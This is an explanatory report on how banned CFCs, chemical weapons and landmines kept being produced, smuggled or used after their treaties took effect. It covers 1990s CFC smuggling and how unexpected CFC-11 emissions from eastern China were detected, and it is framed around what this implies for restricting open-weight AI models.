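# Illicit Production and Residual Use After the Ozone, Chemical Weapons and Landmine Bans, and What It Implies for Restricting AI Models

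## What the three agreements ban and how leakage is counted

The Montreal Protocol (1987), the Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) and the Mine Ban Treaty (1997) ban, respectively, gases that destroy the ozone layer, poison weapons, and mines that go off when a person steps on them. All three things were in wide use when governments negotiated the bans. Each agreement cut production and use sharply, but none eliminated either. The remainder is leakage, meaning production, trade or use of a banned thing that continues after the ban takes effect, whether it violates the agreement or falls outside it. The size of this leakage is relevant to restricting open-weight AI models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, because many people already have them too.

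### The Montreal Protocol

The best-known gases under the protocol are chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs. Manufacturers used them in refrigerators, foam and spray cans, and were making roughly a million tonnes a year by the mid-1980s. CFCs are stable enough to reach the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine, which destroys ozone. The protocol took effect on 1 January 1989 and now has 198 parties. The Ozone Secretariat, the United Nations office that serves the treaty, describes this membership as universal in *Facts and figures on ozone protection*.

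The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries later deadlines than industrial ones. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 2A*, industrial countries first had to hold CFC production and consumption near the 1986 level, then cut both to a quarter of that level from 1994 and to zero from 1 January 1996, except for uses that the parties agree are essential. The Ozone Secretariat's *Article 5* allowed a developing country that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year to delay for ten years. That delay is counted from 2000, the end date in a schedule adopted in London in 1990, so developing countries had until 1 January 2010. Industrial countries later brought their own date forward to 1996, which widened the gap to fourteen years.

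During that gap the same gas was legal to sell in one country and banned in another. Factories in industrial countries could also keep making a capped amount for developing countries. CFC smuggling in the 1990s depended on this overlap between legal supply and bans. The cap fell to 80 per cent of its starting level in 2003, 50 per cent in 2005, 15 per cent in 2007 and zero in 2010.

Nobody inspects the factories on the treaty's behalf. Each party reports its own production, imports and exports once a year, and a committee of parties reviews the figures. Reporting is close to complete. The Ozone Secretariat's *Information provided by parties in accordance with Articles 7 and 9* (2026) records data for 2024 from every party except Armenia. Eight countries had appeared to exceed, or possibly exceed, a limit for 2024, and five of them then corrected their figures and came out compliant. The corrections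 may well be honest, but the committee could not send inspectors to check them. Eritrea's new total for hydrofluorocarbons, the replacement gases that the parties added to the treaty in 2016, was four tonnes under its limit of 169,249 tonnes, measured as the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect. Mozambique's fell from 1,184,182 tonnes to 652,110, against a limit of 655,255.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

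Armies used poison gas on a large scale in the First World War, and Iraq used it against Iranian troops and Kurdish civilians in the 1980s. The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in April 1997 and binds 193 states. Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan never signed it, and Israel signed without ratifying. Members may not develop, make, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons, and they must destroy the weapons and production plants they have. Eight states have declared stockpiles totalling about 72,000 tonnes of agent, most of it Russian and American. These figures come from the states' own reports to inspectors and may differ from what they actually held.

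Those inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague. They watch the destruction of weapons and check civilian chemical plants. According to *Information About the Convention*, a guide from India's national authority for the treaty (NACWC), the original timetable allowed ten years to destroy everything, with one possible extension of up to five years, to 2012.

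Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. Every such chemical is a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and holds it in types and quantities that fit that purpose. OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* calls this rule the general purpose criterion. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical attack and law enforcement. The convention has no closed list of forbidden substances, and the schedules in its annexes only identify chemicals for inspectors to monitor.

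Whether chlorine counts as a chemical weapon depends on its intended use. Waterworks disinfect drinking water with it and industry uses it in enormous amounts, but it is also a choking agent that makes the lungs fill with fluid. A waterworks' tank of chlorine becomes a chemical weapon as soon as someone holds it in order to gas people, even before any attack. Similarly, police may use tear gas on a crowd, but soldiers may not use it as a method of warfare.

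This definition is broad enough to cover a new poison from the day it is invented, but its breadth also makes leakage hard to measure. Investigators can count attacks, or the tonnes of nerve agent that a state failed to declare, but no one can total the world's illicit chlorine, because it is chemically identical to legal chlorine.

### The Mine Ban Treaty

More than fifty countries had made antipersonnel mines before governments agreed to ban them in 1997. The treaty, which took effect in 1999, covers any mine that explodes through the presence, proximity or contact of a person. This includes improvised (home-made) mines if a victim can trigger them. The treaty does not cover devices that a soldier sets off by remote control or mines built for vehicles. Members may not use, stockpile, produce or transfer antipersonnel mines, and they must clear mined land, destroy their stocks and help victims.

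The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) gives the landmine ban's membership as 162 states. Another 35 are outside it, including China, India, Israel, Russia and the United States, according to Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d’interdiction des mines antipersonnel*, a French agency report. All five except Israel are bound by the chemical weapons ban.

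Members of the mine ban treaty report to the United Nations on their own conduct, and no standing inspectorate checks them. Campaigners supply much of the independent evidence, including the *Landmine Monitor*, a yearly survey of use, production and casualties published by the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues sorted 128 arms control treaties into those with independent verification, unverified self-reporting, consultation only, or no oversight. Nearly 40 per cent had no oversight. The paper places the chemical weapons ban among the verified treaties, and the mine ban fits its description of the self-reported ones. The ozone treaty, which is not an arms control agreement, would also fit that description on paper, but scientists can compare its members' reports with measurements of the air.

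### Five kinds of leakage

Leakage reaches the world by five routes, and a measure that stops one of them may do nothing about the others.

A member state can cheat by making, keeping or using the banned thing, as Russia did when it kept producing CFCs after the 1996 deadline. It can also break the rules openly while claiming a right to do so. Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it would suspend the mine ban until its war with Russia ends, but Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2025) points out that the treaty's prohibitions hold during armed conflict. The suspension is therefore unlawful, and Ukrainian mine use counts as a breach by a member.

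States that never joined a treaty are free to continue what it bans. Russia, which is not a party to the Mine Ban Treaty, has laid antipersonnel mines across Ukraine without breaking it. The scope for this kind of leakage depends on membership, and is nil for the ozone treaty, small for the chemical weapons ban and large for the mine ban.

Armed groups, meaning organised forces that are not part of any state, cannot join the treaties. *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that both the army and the militias fighting it lay mines widely in Myanmar. The army's mine-laying counts as use by a non-member state, and the militias' counts as use by armed groups.

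The texts themselves permit much of the leakage. The ozone treaty limits production and consumption, which it defines narrowly, but not emissions. The Ozone Secretariat's *Article 1* defines production as the amount made, minus the amount destroyed by approved methods and any amount used entirely as feedstock, a chemical made to be turned into another. A factory can therefore make thousands of tonnes of a banned gas, convert all of it into plastic, and report production of zero. An earlier wording subtracted only the destroyed amount, and the parties added the feedstock clause later. The exemption is broad because most feedstock never reaches the air, but some escapes from pipes and valves. In 2024 parties reported making almost 596,000 tonnes of substances that the treaty has nominally phased out.

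Article 1 also leaves out gas inside a manufactured product. Old refrigerators and insulating foam still hold CFCs from before the ban. This stored gas, called the bank, escapes slowly over decades as the foam ages and the machines are scrapped, and it can reach the stratosphere without anyone breaking a rule.

Classification alone can determine whether a quantity counts against a treaty's limit. Sri Lanka first reported consuming 34 tonnes of methyl bromide, a fumigant, in 2024, against a limit of zero (the tonnes are weighted by how much ozone the gas destroys). It later confirmed that the fumigant had gone to quarantine and pre-shipment treatment of goods, which the ozone treaty exempts, so its official consumption became 0.0 even though the amount used had not changed. The other two treaties have smaller exemptions. The mine ban, for example, lets members keep a few mines for training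 people to clear them.

Finally, members can leave. A state that withdraws from the mine ban must wait six months, and if it is at war when that period ends, it stays bound until the war ends. The ban had 166 members in December 2025. It has since lost Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland and gained Lebanon, leaving 162. Mines that Poland lays after leaving do not breach the ban, so a count of violations alone would improve as the ban lost members. Counting withdrawal as leakage avoids this problem.

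One of these kinds can turn into another. For example, a chemical company may legally make CFC as feedstock and then sell some of it to a foam factory, which is cheating even though nothing at the plant has changed.

### The baseline problem

A leakage rate is leakage divided by a baseline, and the choice of baseline can affect the rate more than the amount of leakage does. In a hypothetical example, smugglers and secret factories supply 10,000 tonnes of CFC in some year after a ban.

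| Baseline | Size of baseline | Leakage rate |
|---|---|---|
| Peak production before the ban | 1,000,000 tonnes a year | 1 per cent |
| Legal trade in the same year | 50,000 tonnes | 20 per cent |
| Legal limit | 0 tonnes | none: division by zero |

All three rows describe the same 10,000 tonnes. The first measures how much of the original harm remains, and at 1 per cent the ban looks very successful. A customs officer would care more about the second, because it means that about one tonne in six on the market is illegal (10,000 out of 60,000). When the limit is zero, there is no rate to compute, and the only finding is that someone has exceeded the limit.

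The second baseline also changes. If legal trade falls the next year from 50,000 to 20,000 tonnes while smuggling stays at 10,000 tonnes, the rate rises from 20 to 50 per cent. A newspaper could then correctly report that smuggling had more than doubled relative to the legal market, even though the amount smuggled had not changed.

In official data, too, the percentage depends on the baseline. Japan reported 7.9 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride for 2025, again weighted by ozone damage, against a limit of zero. That is about 0.01 per cent of the country's historic consumption baseline of 74,879.2 tonnes, but about 0.04 per cent of its production baseline of 19,602 tonnes. The chemical was for laboratory use, which is exempt, so the excess over the limit has no legal consequence either.

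Choosing a baseline is harder for chemical weapons and mines, because their leakage is often counted in attacks, casualties or countries rather than tonnes. Undeclared nerve agent can be expressed as a fraction of the declared stockpile, but chlorine attacks cannot. A leakage rate is therefore meaningless without its baseline, and rates with different baselines cannot be used to rank treaties.

### Why most counts are minimums

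The numerator is also hard to measure, because smugglers do not report what they move and much of the evidence comes from shipments that were caught. If customs officers seize 50 tonnes of a banned gas, at least 50 tonnes were being smuggled. The true total is the amount seized divided by the share that officers catch, which nobody knows. If they catch 10 per cent, the total is 500 tonnes, and if they catch 2 per cent, it is 2,500. A rise in seizures may mean more smuggling or better policing, and it is impossible to tell which from seizure figures alone.

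The number of confirmed chemical attacks is a minimum for a similar reason. Investigators need access to a site, samples or reliable witnesses, and they tend to lack all of these where fighting is worst. Süddeutsche Zeitung's *So viele Opfer durch Landminen wie seit 2020 nicht mehr* reports that the *Landmine Monitor* recorded at least 6,929 people killed or injured by mines and other leftover explosives in 2025, and that its researchers acknowledge the true number is probably higher. That total is not a count of treaty breaches, because it includes casualties from unexploded shells, from mines that date from before 1999 and from mines that non-members laid legally.

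Researchers can avoid this problem only for the ozone treaty. They measure CFCs in the air and make a top-down estimate of emissions from the readings. They then compare it with a bottom-up estimate based on reported production, sales and equipment. A gap between the two can reveal production that nobody reported or seized. Unlike a seizure total, the top-down estimate can be too high or too low.

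This method can miss small amounts of illegal production, though, largely because emissions from the bank are uncertain. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022), the review that the treaty's scientific panel writes at least every four years, discusses the unexpected emissions of CFC-11, one of the two most used CFCs, that researchers had recently found. CFC-11 emissions had since fallen substantially, but the panel could not determine whether all of the unexpected emissions had stopped. The monitoring network had too many gaps, and the rate at which old foam and equipment release their gas was too uncertain to rule out a small illegal factory still running.

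## CFC smuggling in the 1990s

The first large-scale evasion of the Montreal Protocol went through ordinary seaports. In the mid-1990s, traders bought CFC-12, the gas in most car air conditioners, in countries that still made it and sold it in the United States and western Europe, where governments were ending production. The treaty had no provision against this. *International Environmental Crime* (Brack and Hayman 2002), a paper for a workshop at Chatham House in London, concluded that the treaty's drafters could have foreseen the smuggling and should have required import and export licences from the beginning.

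### Why smuggling paid

Governments cut the supply of CFC-12 much faster than people replaced the machines that ran on it. American companies were allowed to make 150 million pounds of CFCs in 1995, but almost none for domestic use from 1996. Yet the Associated Press reported in January 1997 that some 80 million American cars still used CFC-12. Long-lived air conditioners in buildings added to the demand. Owners could legally refill all these machines, but only with old stocks or recycled gas.

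The main obstacle to switching from CFCs was the cost of adapting or replacing equipment. The new refrigerants themselves were often cheaper and better than the gases they replaced, according to Brack and Hayman. The owner of a leaking car air conditioner could pay for a conversion or buy another CFC refill, and smuggling kept refills available.

An American tax on CFCs widened smugglers' profit margin. It began in 1990 at $1.37 a pound and had risen to $5.35 by 1995. That year a 30-pound cylinder sold legally for about $250, including $160 in tax that a smuggler charging the same price could keep. Smuggling was therefore profitable even while American factories were still making CFC-12, and much of the early trade was in effect tax evasion. The trade was large enough to push prices down. DuPont, the biggest American producer, saw CFCs on sale for less than it thought anyone could make them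 for, and decided not to use its full production allowance for 1995.

The price gap grew once the ban took effect. CFCs cost less than $2 a pound in India or Mexico, according to the Associated Press, and $13 to $20 a pound on the American black market. A 30-pound cylinder bought for under $60 would sell for $390 to $600.

Foreign factories could still supply large quantities of CFCs. Russia missed the 1996 phase-out deadline, and the seven plants still running there that year had a capacity of 52,700 tonnes, half of it for export, according to a United Nations figure cited in *It comes and it goes*, a 1997 article in the Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth. China, whose deadline was 2010, raised its output from 4,500 tonnes in 1986 to 44,000 in 1996, according to *Crime and Crime Again* (2023) by the Environmental Investigation Agency, a London campaign group whose investigators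 posed as buyers to study the trade.

### How the gas got in

CFC-12 has no colour or smell, so a customs officer needs a chemical test to tell it from a legal refrigerant. Most smugglers relied on false paperwork and brought their cargo in openly.

Smugglers often relabelled new CFCs as recycled. The Montreal Protocol does not count recycled gas as production or consumption, and American tax law exempted gas recovered from old machines. Some traders added a little water vapour so that new gas would seem used if anyone tested it. In 1997 a Chinese exporter told undercover buyers from the Environmental Investigation Agency that customers asked his firm to lower the purity for this reason. In 1995 the European Commission licensed a British company to import 2,000 tonnes of CFCs described as recycled from Russia, even though Russia was still making new gas and had no incentives for recovering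 used gas.

Smugglers also diverted cargo in transit. Because developing countries could still buy CFCs, a container could legally pass through an American port untaxed on its way to Latin America. The smuggler filed papers for that journey, kept the container in the United States and sold the gas there. Welch's law review article *HFC Smuggling* (2017) describes a variation called triangulation, in which smugglers sent a container to a country that made CFCs, filled it, labelled the contents as something else and shipped it back.

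By the late 1990s, smugglers in Europe usually labelled CFC-12 as HCFC-22, one of the hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which damage ozone less than CFCs and replaced them in many uses. A row of genuine HCFC-22 cylinders just inside the container door would satisfy an officer who checked only those.

When enforcement made Florida risky, smugglers supplying the American market moved to the Mexican border, and by January 1997 officials described a pattern much like drug smuggling. Jim Vallette, a trade analyst who worked with environmental groups, told the Associated Press that smugglers would keep adapting as long as factories anywhere kept producing CFCs.

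### Operation Cool Breeze

The US Customs Service ran Operation Cool Breeze, its campaign against CFC smuggling, from Miami with investigators from the Environmental Protection Agency, the FBI and the Justice Department. A Florida prosecutor ranked CFCs second only to cocaine by value among the contraband passing through the port. In July 1995 Adi Dara Dubash became the first smuggler the government successfully prosecuted. He pleaded guilty to importing 8,400 containers of CFCs and received 22 months in prison and a $6,000 fine.

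A much larger case followed within weeks. Irma Henneberg, of Fort Lauderdale, had filed customs documents falsely showing that shipments of CFCs had left the United States. *Holes in the Ozone Treaty*, an article from the time of the verdict, puts the cargo at 209 containers of 18 tons each, or 3,762 tons. The gas had a retail value of $52 million, and the unpaid tax was about $32 million. The court convicted her on 34 counts, all concerning false cargo documents, so prosecutors did not have to recover the gas, most of which had presumably gone into American cars by then. The Environmental Investigation Agency records a five-year sentence for the manager of a Florida shipping firm, apparently in the same case.

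In its first full year, Cool Breeze led to the seizure of more than 500 tons of CFCs. Welch puts the lost tax on these at $40 million, but at the 1995 rate the tax on 500 tons would have been only about $5 million, so the larger figure probably includes CFCs that agents traced but never seized. Between 1998 and mid-2003, 119 defendants pleaded guilty or lost at trial, and courts imposed $40 million in fines and 76 years in prison, an average of under eight months per defendant.

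European authorities moved more slowly. Their first big case began in 1997, when a Belgian company grew suspicious of "recycled" CFCs that it had bought from a German firm, Taifun. The cylinders had Chinese markings, and tests showed that the gas was too pure to be second-hand. Over three years, Taifun had imported 650 tonnes of CFCs and 365 tonnes of halons, fire-extinguishing gases covered by the same ban. CFC-12 cost $2 a kilogram in China and sold for $35 in Europe as recycled gas. If Taifun bought and sold all its CFCs at those prices, its gross margin was about $21 million. In 2001 its director received a suspended sentence and a fine equivalent to €230,000.

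### How much gas crossed the borders

By January 1997 American officers had confiscated 1.5 million pounds (680 tonnes) of CFCs. Officials estimated that smugglers had brought in 20 million pounds (about 9,100 tonnes) during 1996 alone, and American authorities put the inflow of CFC-12 in 1994–95 at 7,500 to 15,000 tonnes. By these estimates, officers had seized 3 to 4 per cent of the 16,600 to 24,100 tonnes smuggled in from 1994 to 1996. Investigators uncovered much more smuggled gas through documents than through searches, since Henneberg's false papers alone covered five times as much as customs had confiscated.

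This comparison depends on the inflow figures, and the officials quoted in 1997 did not explain how they arrived at theirs. Ozone Action, an American campaign group, used export and import documents to estimate inflows of 22,000 tons in 1994 and about 10,000 in 1995. Its 1995 figure equals the officials' 20 million pounds for 1996, so one may have come from the other. In 1995 industry and government jointly estimated 40 million pounds a year, twice as much. At about the same time, Down To Earth's *The ozone piracy* put the smuggled share of the shrinking American market at as much as 30 per cent.

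For Europe, at least, the method behind the estimate is known. The Dehon Group, which held about a third of the European CFC business, estimated the whole market from its own sales, subtracted all legal supply and attributed the remainder to smuggling.

| Europe, tonnes of CFCs | 1992 | 1995 | 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total sales | 34,800 | 14,000 | 9,500 |
| Legal production | 34,300 | 0 | 0 |
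| Stockpiles | 0 | 5,000 | 2,000 |
| Recycling | 500 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Remainder, attributed to smuggling | 0 | 8,000 | 6,500 |

The method depends on good figures for stockpiles, because it counts any hidden legal stock as smuggled. Between 1995 and 1996 the estimated amount smuggled fell by 19 per cent, but its share of the European market rose from 57 to 68 per cent because legal supply fell faster.

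Three global totals circulate, and none comes with a calculation like Dehon's. *Unfinished Business*, a 2001 report by Clark and Newman for the Environmental Investigation Agency, gives the lowest, 20,000 tonnes a year, and equates it with over 12 per cent of world production of ozone-depleting gases. Ozone Action's 1994 figure for the United States, 22,000 short tons, also converts to about 20,000 tonnes. That may be a coincidence, or the US figure may have been repeated as a global one.

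The 30,000-tonne figure comes from a 1997 article in Down To Earth, which attributes the trade mainly to the Russian factories. Down To Earth also printed it in an account of a seminar where Brack spoke, so it may have originated there. The figure is hard to reconcile with the Russian plants' capacity of 52,700 tonnes. Half of that, the share meant for export, is about 26,000 tonnes, so smugglers would have needed all of it and some of the gas meant for Russians. *Illegal CFCs*, a 2001 trade magazine column by Dini, used "over 30,000 tons" for smuggling from developing countries to developed ones, which would exclude Russia because it was not a developing country under the treaty.

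Brack and Hayman reported government and industry estimates that 16,000 to 38,000 tonnes of CFCs were smuggled in 1995, the probable peak year. They equated the upper estimate with 15 per cent of world consumption. Later sources omit the lower estimate. EFCTC's *A Brief History of Illegal Trade in ODSs and HFCs*, a page from a European industry group for makers of these gases, gives "up to 38,000 tons" and equates it with 20 per cent of legal trade. In 2012 the Environmental Investigation Agency's *Tracing suspicious shipments of ozone-depleting Substances* gave 40,000 tonnes a year for the late 1990s, after the probable peak.

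Adding the regional estimates gives a rough check on the total. Dehon's 8,000 tonnes for Europe in 1995 plus 9,100 to 18,100 tonnes (20 to 40 million pounds) for the United States makes 17,000 to 26,000 tonnes. The sum reaches 38,000 tonnes only if the highest US guess is added to the top of the 10,000 to 20,000 tonnes that industry analysts gave for Europe. The best-supported total is therefore near 20,000 tonnes, although smuggling into other regions would raise it.

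### What ended the first wave

By about 2000, smuggling into the United States had clearly declined, and smuggling into Europe probably had too, though nobody measured either decline precisely. People usually attribute the decline to trade licences, the closure of the Russian factories and the replacement of old equipment. The dates of these changes help show how much each contributed.

Governments agreed on the licences in September 1997, at the meeting where the Environmental Investigation Agency presented its undercover findings from China. Each party had to license imports and exports of controlled gases, whether new, used or recycled. Officers could then seize any unlicensed shipment at either end of its journey, and governments could compare one country's export records with another's import records. But the system came too late to explain the decline of the 1990s, because it was due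 to start only around 2000, and by October 2001 just 63 countries had ratified the amendment that contained it.

Licences were also easy to evade where nobody enforced them. Nepal's system capped imports at 26 tonnes for 2001, but Nepalese traders held letters of credit, which the new rules required for importing, for 368 tonnes. The Chinese firm Ningbo Sino-Resource, which had offered smuggled CFCs to the agency's buyers in the 1990s, did so again in 2005 under a new name. It had used up its export licence, so it proposed to pack the gas as a legal refrigerant.

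Comparing trade records helped once countries began doing it. Terra Daily's *CFC smuggling key challenge in Asia* summarises a United Nations study of trade in 2004, which found that about half of the legal CFC exports from China and India to six Asian countries were missing from the importers' statistics. Since 2006, an informal system has let officials check a shipment with their counterparts in the other country before it moves. According to the Environmental Investigation Agency, checks reported for a 2019 customs award stopped more than 2,000 tonnes of illegal trade among 11 countries.

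The World Bank raised the money to shut down Russian production, which was due to stop by the end of 2000. This permanently removed a very large source, but it probably did more to prevent a revival of smuggling than to cause its decline. China had begun to displace Russia as the main supplier of smuggled CFCs by 1997, and American and European smuggling was already falling before the Russian plants shut. China later closed its own CFC plants under an agreement that paid it to finish by 2007, three years ahead of the treaty's deadline. Brack and Hayman thought that paying factories to close might be the most cost-effective remedy.

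The scrapping of old equipment explains more of the early fall, because each scrapped car reduced demand for CFCs. Dehon's figures show total European CFC sales dropping by about a third in a single year. Brack and Hayman expected this decline in demand to end the problem in time. Smuggling slowed the decline because cheap refills gave owners a reason to keep old machines. The European Union sped it up by banning the sale and use of CFCs. The ban also made smuggling easier to spot, since sellers could no longer pass off new gas as recycled. The United States still allowed sales of old stock and recycled gas, and relied more on prosecutions.

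The timing suggests that smuggling in the industrial countries declined mainly because of falling demand and American prosecutions, and that licences and factory closures mattered more afterwards. No data separate the effect of the prosecutions from the effect of old cars being scrapped.

### Developing countries and replacement gases

Smuggling reached developing countries once their limits began in 1999. India taxed CFC imports at 54 per cent and neighbouring Nepal at about 5 per cent, so Indian brokers shipped CFCs through Indian ports to Nepal under customs seal, then smuggled them back in small loads, often on handcarts. Investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency watched traders in the border town of Birganj store the cylinders, hide them in sacks and take them across the border. About 880 tonnes entered India between early 1999 and 2000, or 12 per cent of the country's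 annual consumption. Most of it had been legally produced in Europe for developing countries and came through Dubai.

By 2005 the illegal CFC trade was 7,000 to 14,000 tonnes a year, or 10 to 20 per cent of legal trade, according to Ezra Clark of the Environmental Investigation Agency, whose figures appear in the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Illegal trade of ODS*. The percentage is similar to some figures for the 1990s, but the tonnage was probably lower.

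Each replacement gas has since gone through a similar cycle of restriction and smuggling. In 2007 the parties moved the HCFC phase-out forward to 2020 for industrial countries and 2030 for developing ones. In 2010 American prosecutors won a case against the Kroy Corporation for importing 418 tonnes of HCFC-22, using the same kinds of false declarations and layered containers as CFC smugglers. Customs services worldwide seized more than 1,300 tonnes of ozone-depleting gases between September 2012 and April 2014, most of it HCFC-22, according to VASA's *Huge illegal ozone-depleting substance haul* (2015).

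Smugglers later turned to HFCs, which trap heat but do not deplete ozone. The European Union began to limit HFCs by quota in 2015. By 2018 the quota had cut supply by 37 per cent, and prices had risen to between six and thirteen times their 2015 level. Smugglers brought in Chinese gas through Russia and Ukraine, and through Turkey and Albania. The EU measures its quota by warming effect, so strongly warming gases use up more of it per kilogram and became the most attractive to smuggle. In 2020 a manufacturer's representative estimated the profit on one illegal shipment at €200,000, and the fine could be as low as €5,000.

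EFCTC's *The Biggest Black Market You've Never Heard Of* (2020) estimated that HFCs with the warming effect of 15 million tonnes of carbon dioxide were probably going to be smuggled into the EU. It based this on Chinese exports to countries neighbouring the EU, which had risen by more than normal market growth could explain. The estimate could well be too high, because some of that gas may have stayed in those countries and EFCTC represents companies that lose sales to smugglers. Seizures from 2018 to 2020 totalled 918 tonnes of gas, with the warming effect of about 2.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide.

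The Environmental Investigation Agency estimates that the illegal HFC trade in the EU was 20 to 30 per cent the size of the legal trade in 2021, the latest year for which it gives a rate. The EU tightened its rules in 2024, but official records would not show whether this has worked, because parties report smuggling cases to the Ozone Secretariat only voluntarily. They reported seizures of 1,781 tonnes for 2002 to early 2023, while the agency found seizures of 5,866 tonnes in public sources for roughly the same period.

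The United States now limits HFCs too, and prosecutors are again handling cases from the Mexican border. In February 2026 a court sentenced a person caught at Brownsville, Texas, with 17 cylinders of HFCs in a vehicle (Refindustry, 2026).

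## The unexpected CFC-11 emissions from eastern China

The smugglers of the 1990s mostly sold legally made CFCs. From 2010 the Montreal Protocol allowed no country to make CFCs for foam or refrigeration, so any large new supply had to come from illegal production. The biggest case found so far involved CFC-11, which manufacturers had used mainly to make insulating foam. Atmospheric chemists discovered it because the gas's concentration in the air was falling more slowly than expected.

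### How air measurements reveal production

All the CFC-11 in the air was manufactured. The oldest air extracted from polar snow dates from before industrial production and contains no detectable CFC-11, according to *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11* (Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues, 2021), a review for the treaty's scientific panel. The best estimate of the gas's atmospheric lifetime, the average time it stays in the air before breaking down, is 52 years, with a likely range of 43 to 67.

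The total amount of the gas in the atmosphere, called the burden, therefore depends on two things. Emissions add to it, and sunlight removes a nearly constant fraction each year, equal to one divided by the lifetime:

*change in burden per year = emissions − (burden ÷ lifetime)*

Researchers can measure the burden and its yearly change, and they have estimates of the lifetime, so they can rearrange the equation to find emissions:

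*emissions = change in burden per year + (burden ÷ lifetime)*

A few stations can measure the total amount of CFC-11 in the atmosphere, because the gas is long-lived and winds mix it so well that its concentration differs by only about 1 per cent from pole to pole. Researchers measure the concentration in parts per trillion (ppt), the number of CFC-11 molecules per trillion molecules of air. Chipperfield and colleagues calculate that releasing 100,000 tonnes would raise the world average by 4.3 ppt, so 1 ppt corresponds to about 23,300 tonnes.

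The concentration of CFC-11 peaked at about 265 ppt around 1994 and had fallen to about 229 ppt by 2017. It fell by 2.1 ppt a year from 2002 to 2012, but by only 1.1 ppt a year from 2015 to 2017, according to *An unexpected and persistent increases in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018), a fact sheet from NOAA, the US agency that runs one of the two global networks measuring the gas. The expected fall for 2015 to 2017 was 2.5 ppt a year. The table below shows the emissions that each rate implies, using a lifetime of 57.5 years, which NOAA's scientists adopted for their main estimate, and average concentrations calculated back from the 2017 figure.

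| | 2002–2012, measured | 2015–2017, measured | 2015–2017, expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average concentration | 245 ppt | 230 ppt | 230 ppt |
| Destroyed each year (concentration ÷ 57.5) | 4.3 ppt | 4.0 ppt | 4.0 ppt |
| Fall in concentration each year | 2.1 ppt | 1.1 ppt | 2.5 ppt |
| Emissions (destroyed minus fall) | 2.2 ppt | 2.9 ppt | 1.5 ppt |
| Emissions in tonnes a year | 51,000 | 68,000 | 35,000 |

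With no emissions, the concentration of CFC-11 would have fallen by 4.0 ppt a year in 2015–2017. It fell by 1.1 ppt a year, so emissions must have replaced the other 2.9 ppt, or about 68,000 tonnes a year. That is 17,000 tonnes a year more than in the earlier decade, although the concentration fell in both periods. Part of the slowdown is natural, because sunlight destroys less gas when there is less of it. But if emissions had stayed at 51,000 tonnes a year, the concentration would still have fallen by 1.8 ppt a year.

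Emissions were expected to fall faster than they had before, because with production at zero the only legal source was the bank of CFC-11 in old foam and equipment, which shrinks as it leaks. Actual emissions were 33,000 tonnes a year above the expected figure, nearly twice the increase over the previous decade.

### The 2018 discovery

Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), most of them NOAA scientists, first publicly reported the increase in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, published in *Nature*. Staff at 12 remote sites, from the Canadian Arctic to the South Pole, filled pairs of flasks with air about once a week and sent them to a laboratory in Colorado, which analysed them on two different instruments. Automatic instruments at six of the sites also measured the air several times a day. All three sets of measurements showed the slowdown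 in the decline of CFC-11 concentrations, so a faulty instrument could not have caused it.

The team used a more detailed version of the calculation above, with separate compartments for the lower atmosphere in each hemisphere and for the stratosphere. They estimated emissions of 54,000 tonnes a year for 2002–2012 and 67,000 for 2014–2016, each with an uncertainty of 3,000. Annual emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes (±5,000), or about 25 per cent. Governments reported almost no production over the same period, with 400 tonnes of CFC-11 in 2010 and less in each of the next four years.

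The concentration of CFC-11 could in principle have fallen more slowly without new emissions. If air had begun to move more slowly between the lower atmosphere and the stratosphere, sunlight would have destroyed less of the gas. Montzka and colleagues tested this explanation in several ways.

Researchers first compared CFC-11 levels in the two hemispheres. Most industry is in the Northern Hemisphere, so northern air contains slightly more CFC-11 than southern air, and the gap widens when emissions rise. It grew from 1.8 ppt in 2012 to 2.9 ppt in 2014–2017. Slower mixing between the hemispheres could also widen the gap, but to explain this increase, the time air takes to cross between them would have had to lengthen from 1.1 to 1.7 years. Other industrial gases would then have built up in the north as well, and measurements of those gases were consistent with a change in crossing time of no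 more than about 10 per cent.

The team then ran three-dimensional simulations of the atmosphere with the recorded winds. With emissions held constant after 2012, the simulated concentration fell faster than the measured one, so changing winds could explain only part of the slowdown. The team warned that its estimate of the increase in emissions might be as much as 50 per cent too high. A later analysis, which Chipperfield and colleagues summarise, corrected for the winds directly and still found an increase of 13,000 tonnes a year between 2008–2012 and 2014–2017, though with a wider uncertainty of 7,000 tonnes.

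Measurements at the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii suggested where the emissions came from. Polluted air from eastern Asia reaches the observatory every autumn, carrying HCFC-22, a refrigerant, and dichloromethane, a solvent. Levels of these two chemicals had risen and fallen together since at least 2009, but CFC-11 began to rise and fall with them only after 2012. The team used weather records to trace the polluted samples back to eastern Asia. By comparing the amounts of each gas, the team roughly estimated that China emitted 30,000 to 40,000 tonnes of CFC-11 a year in 2014–2017, but cautioned that the data could not firmly identify the source.

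### Why old foam could not explain the rise

The increase in emissions would have been legal if it had come from the bank, the CFC-11 still contained in existing products. In 2008 the bank was an estimated 1.42 million tonnes, mostly in foam, so even a small rise in its leak rate would release a lot of gas. NOAA calculated that, to explain the increase, the share of the bank escaping each year would have had to double in ten years, from 3.5 to 7 per cent.

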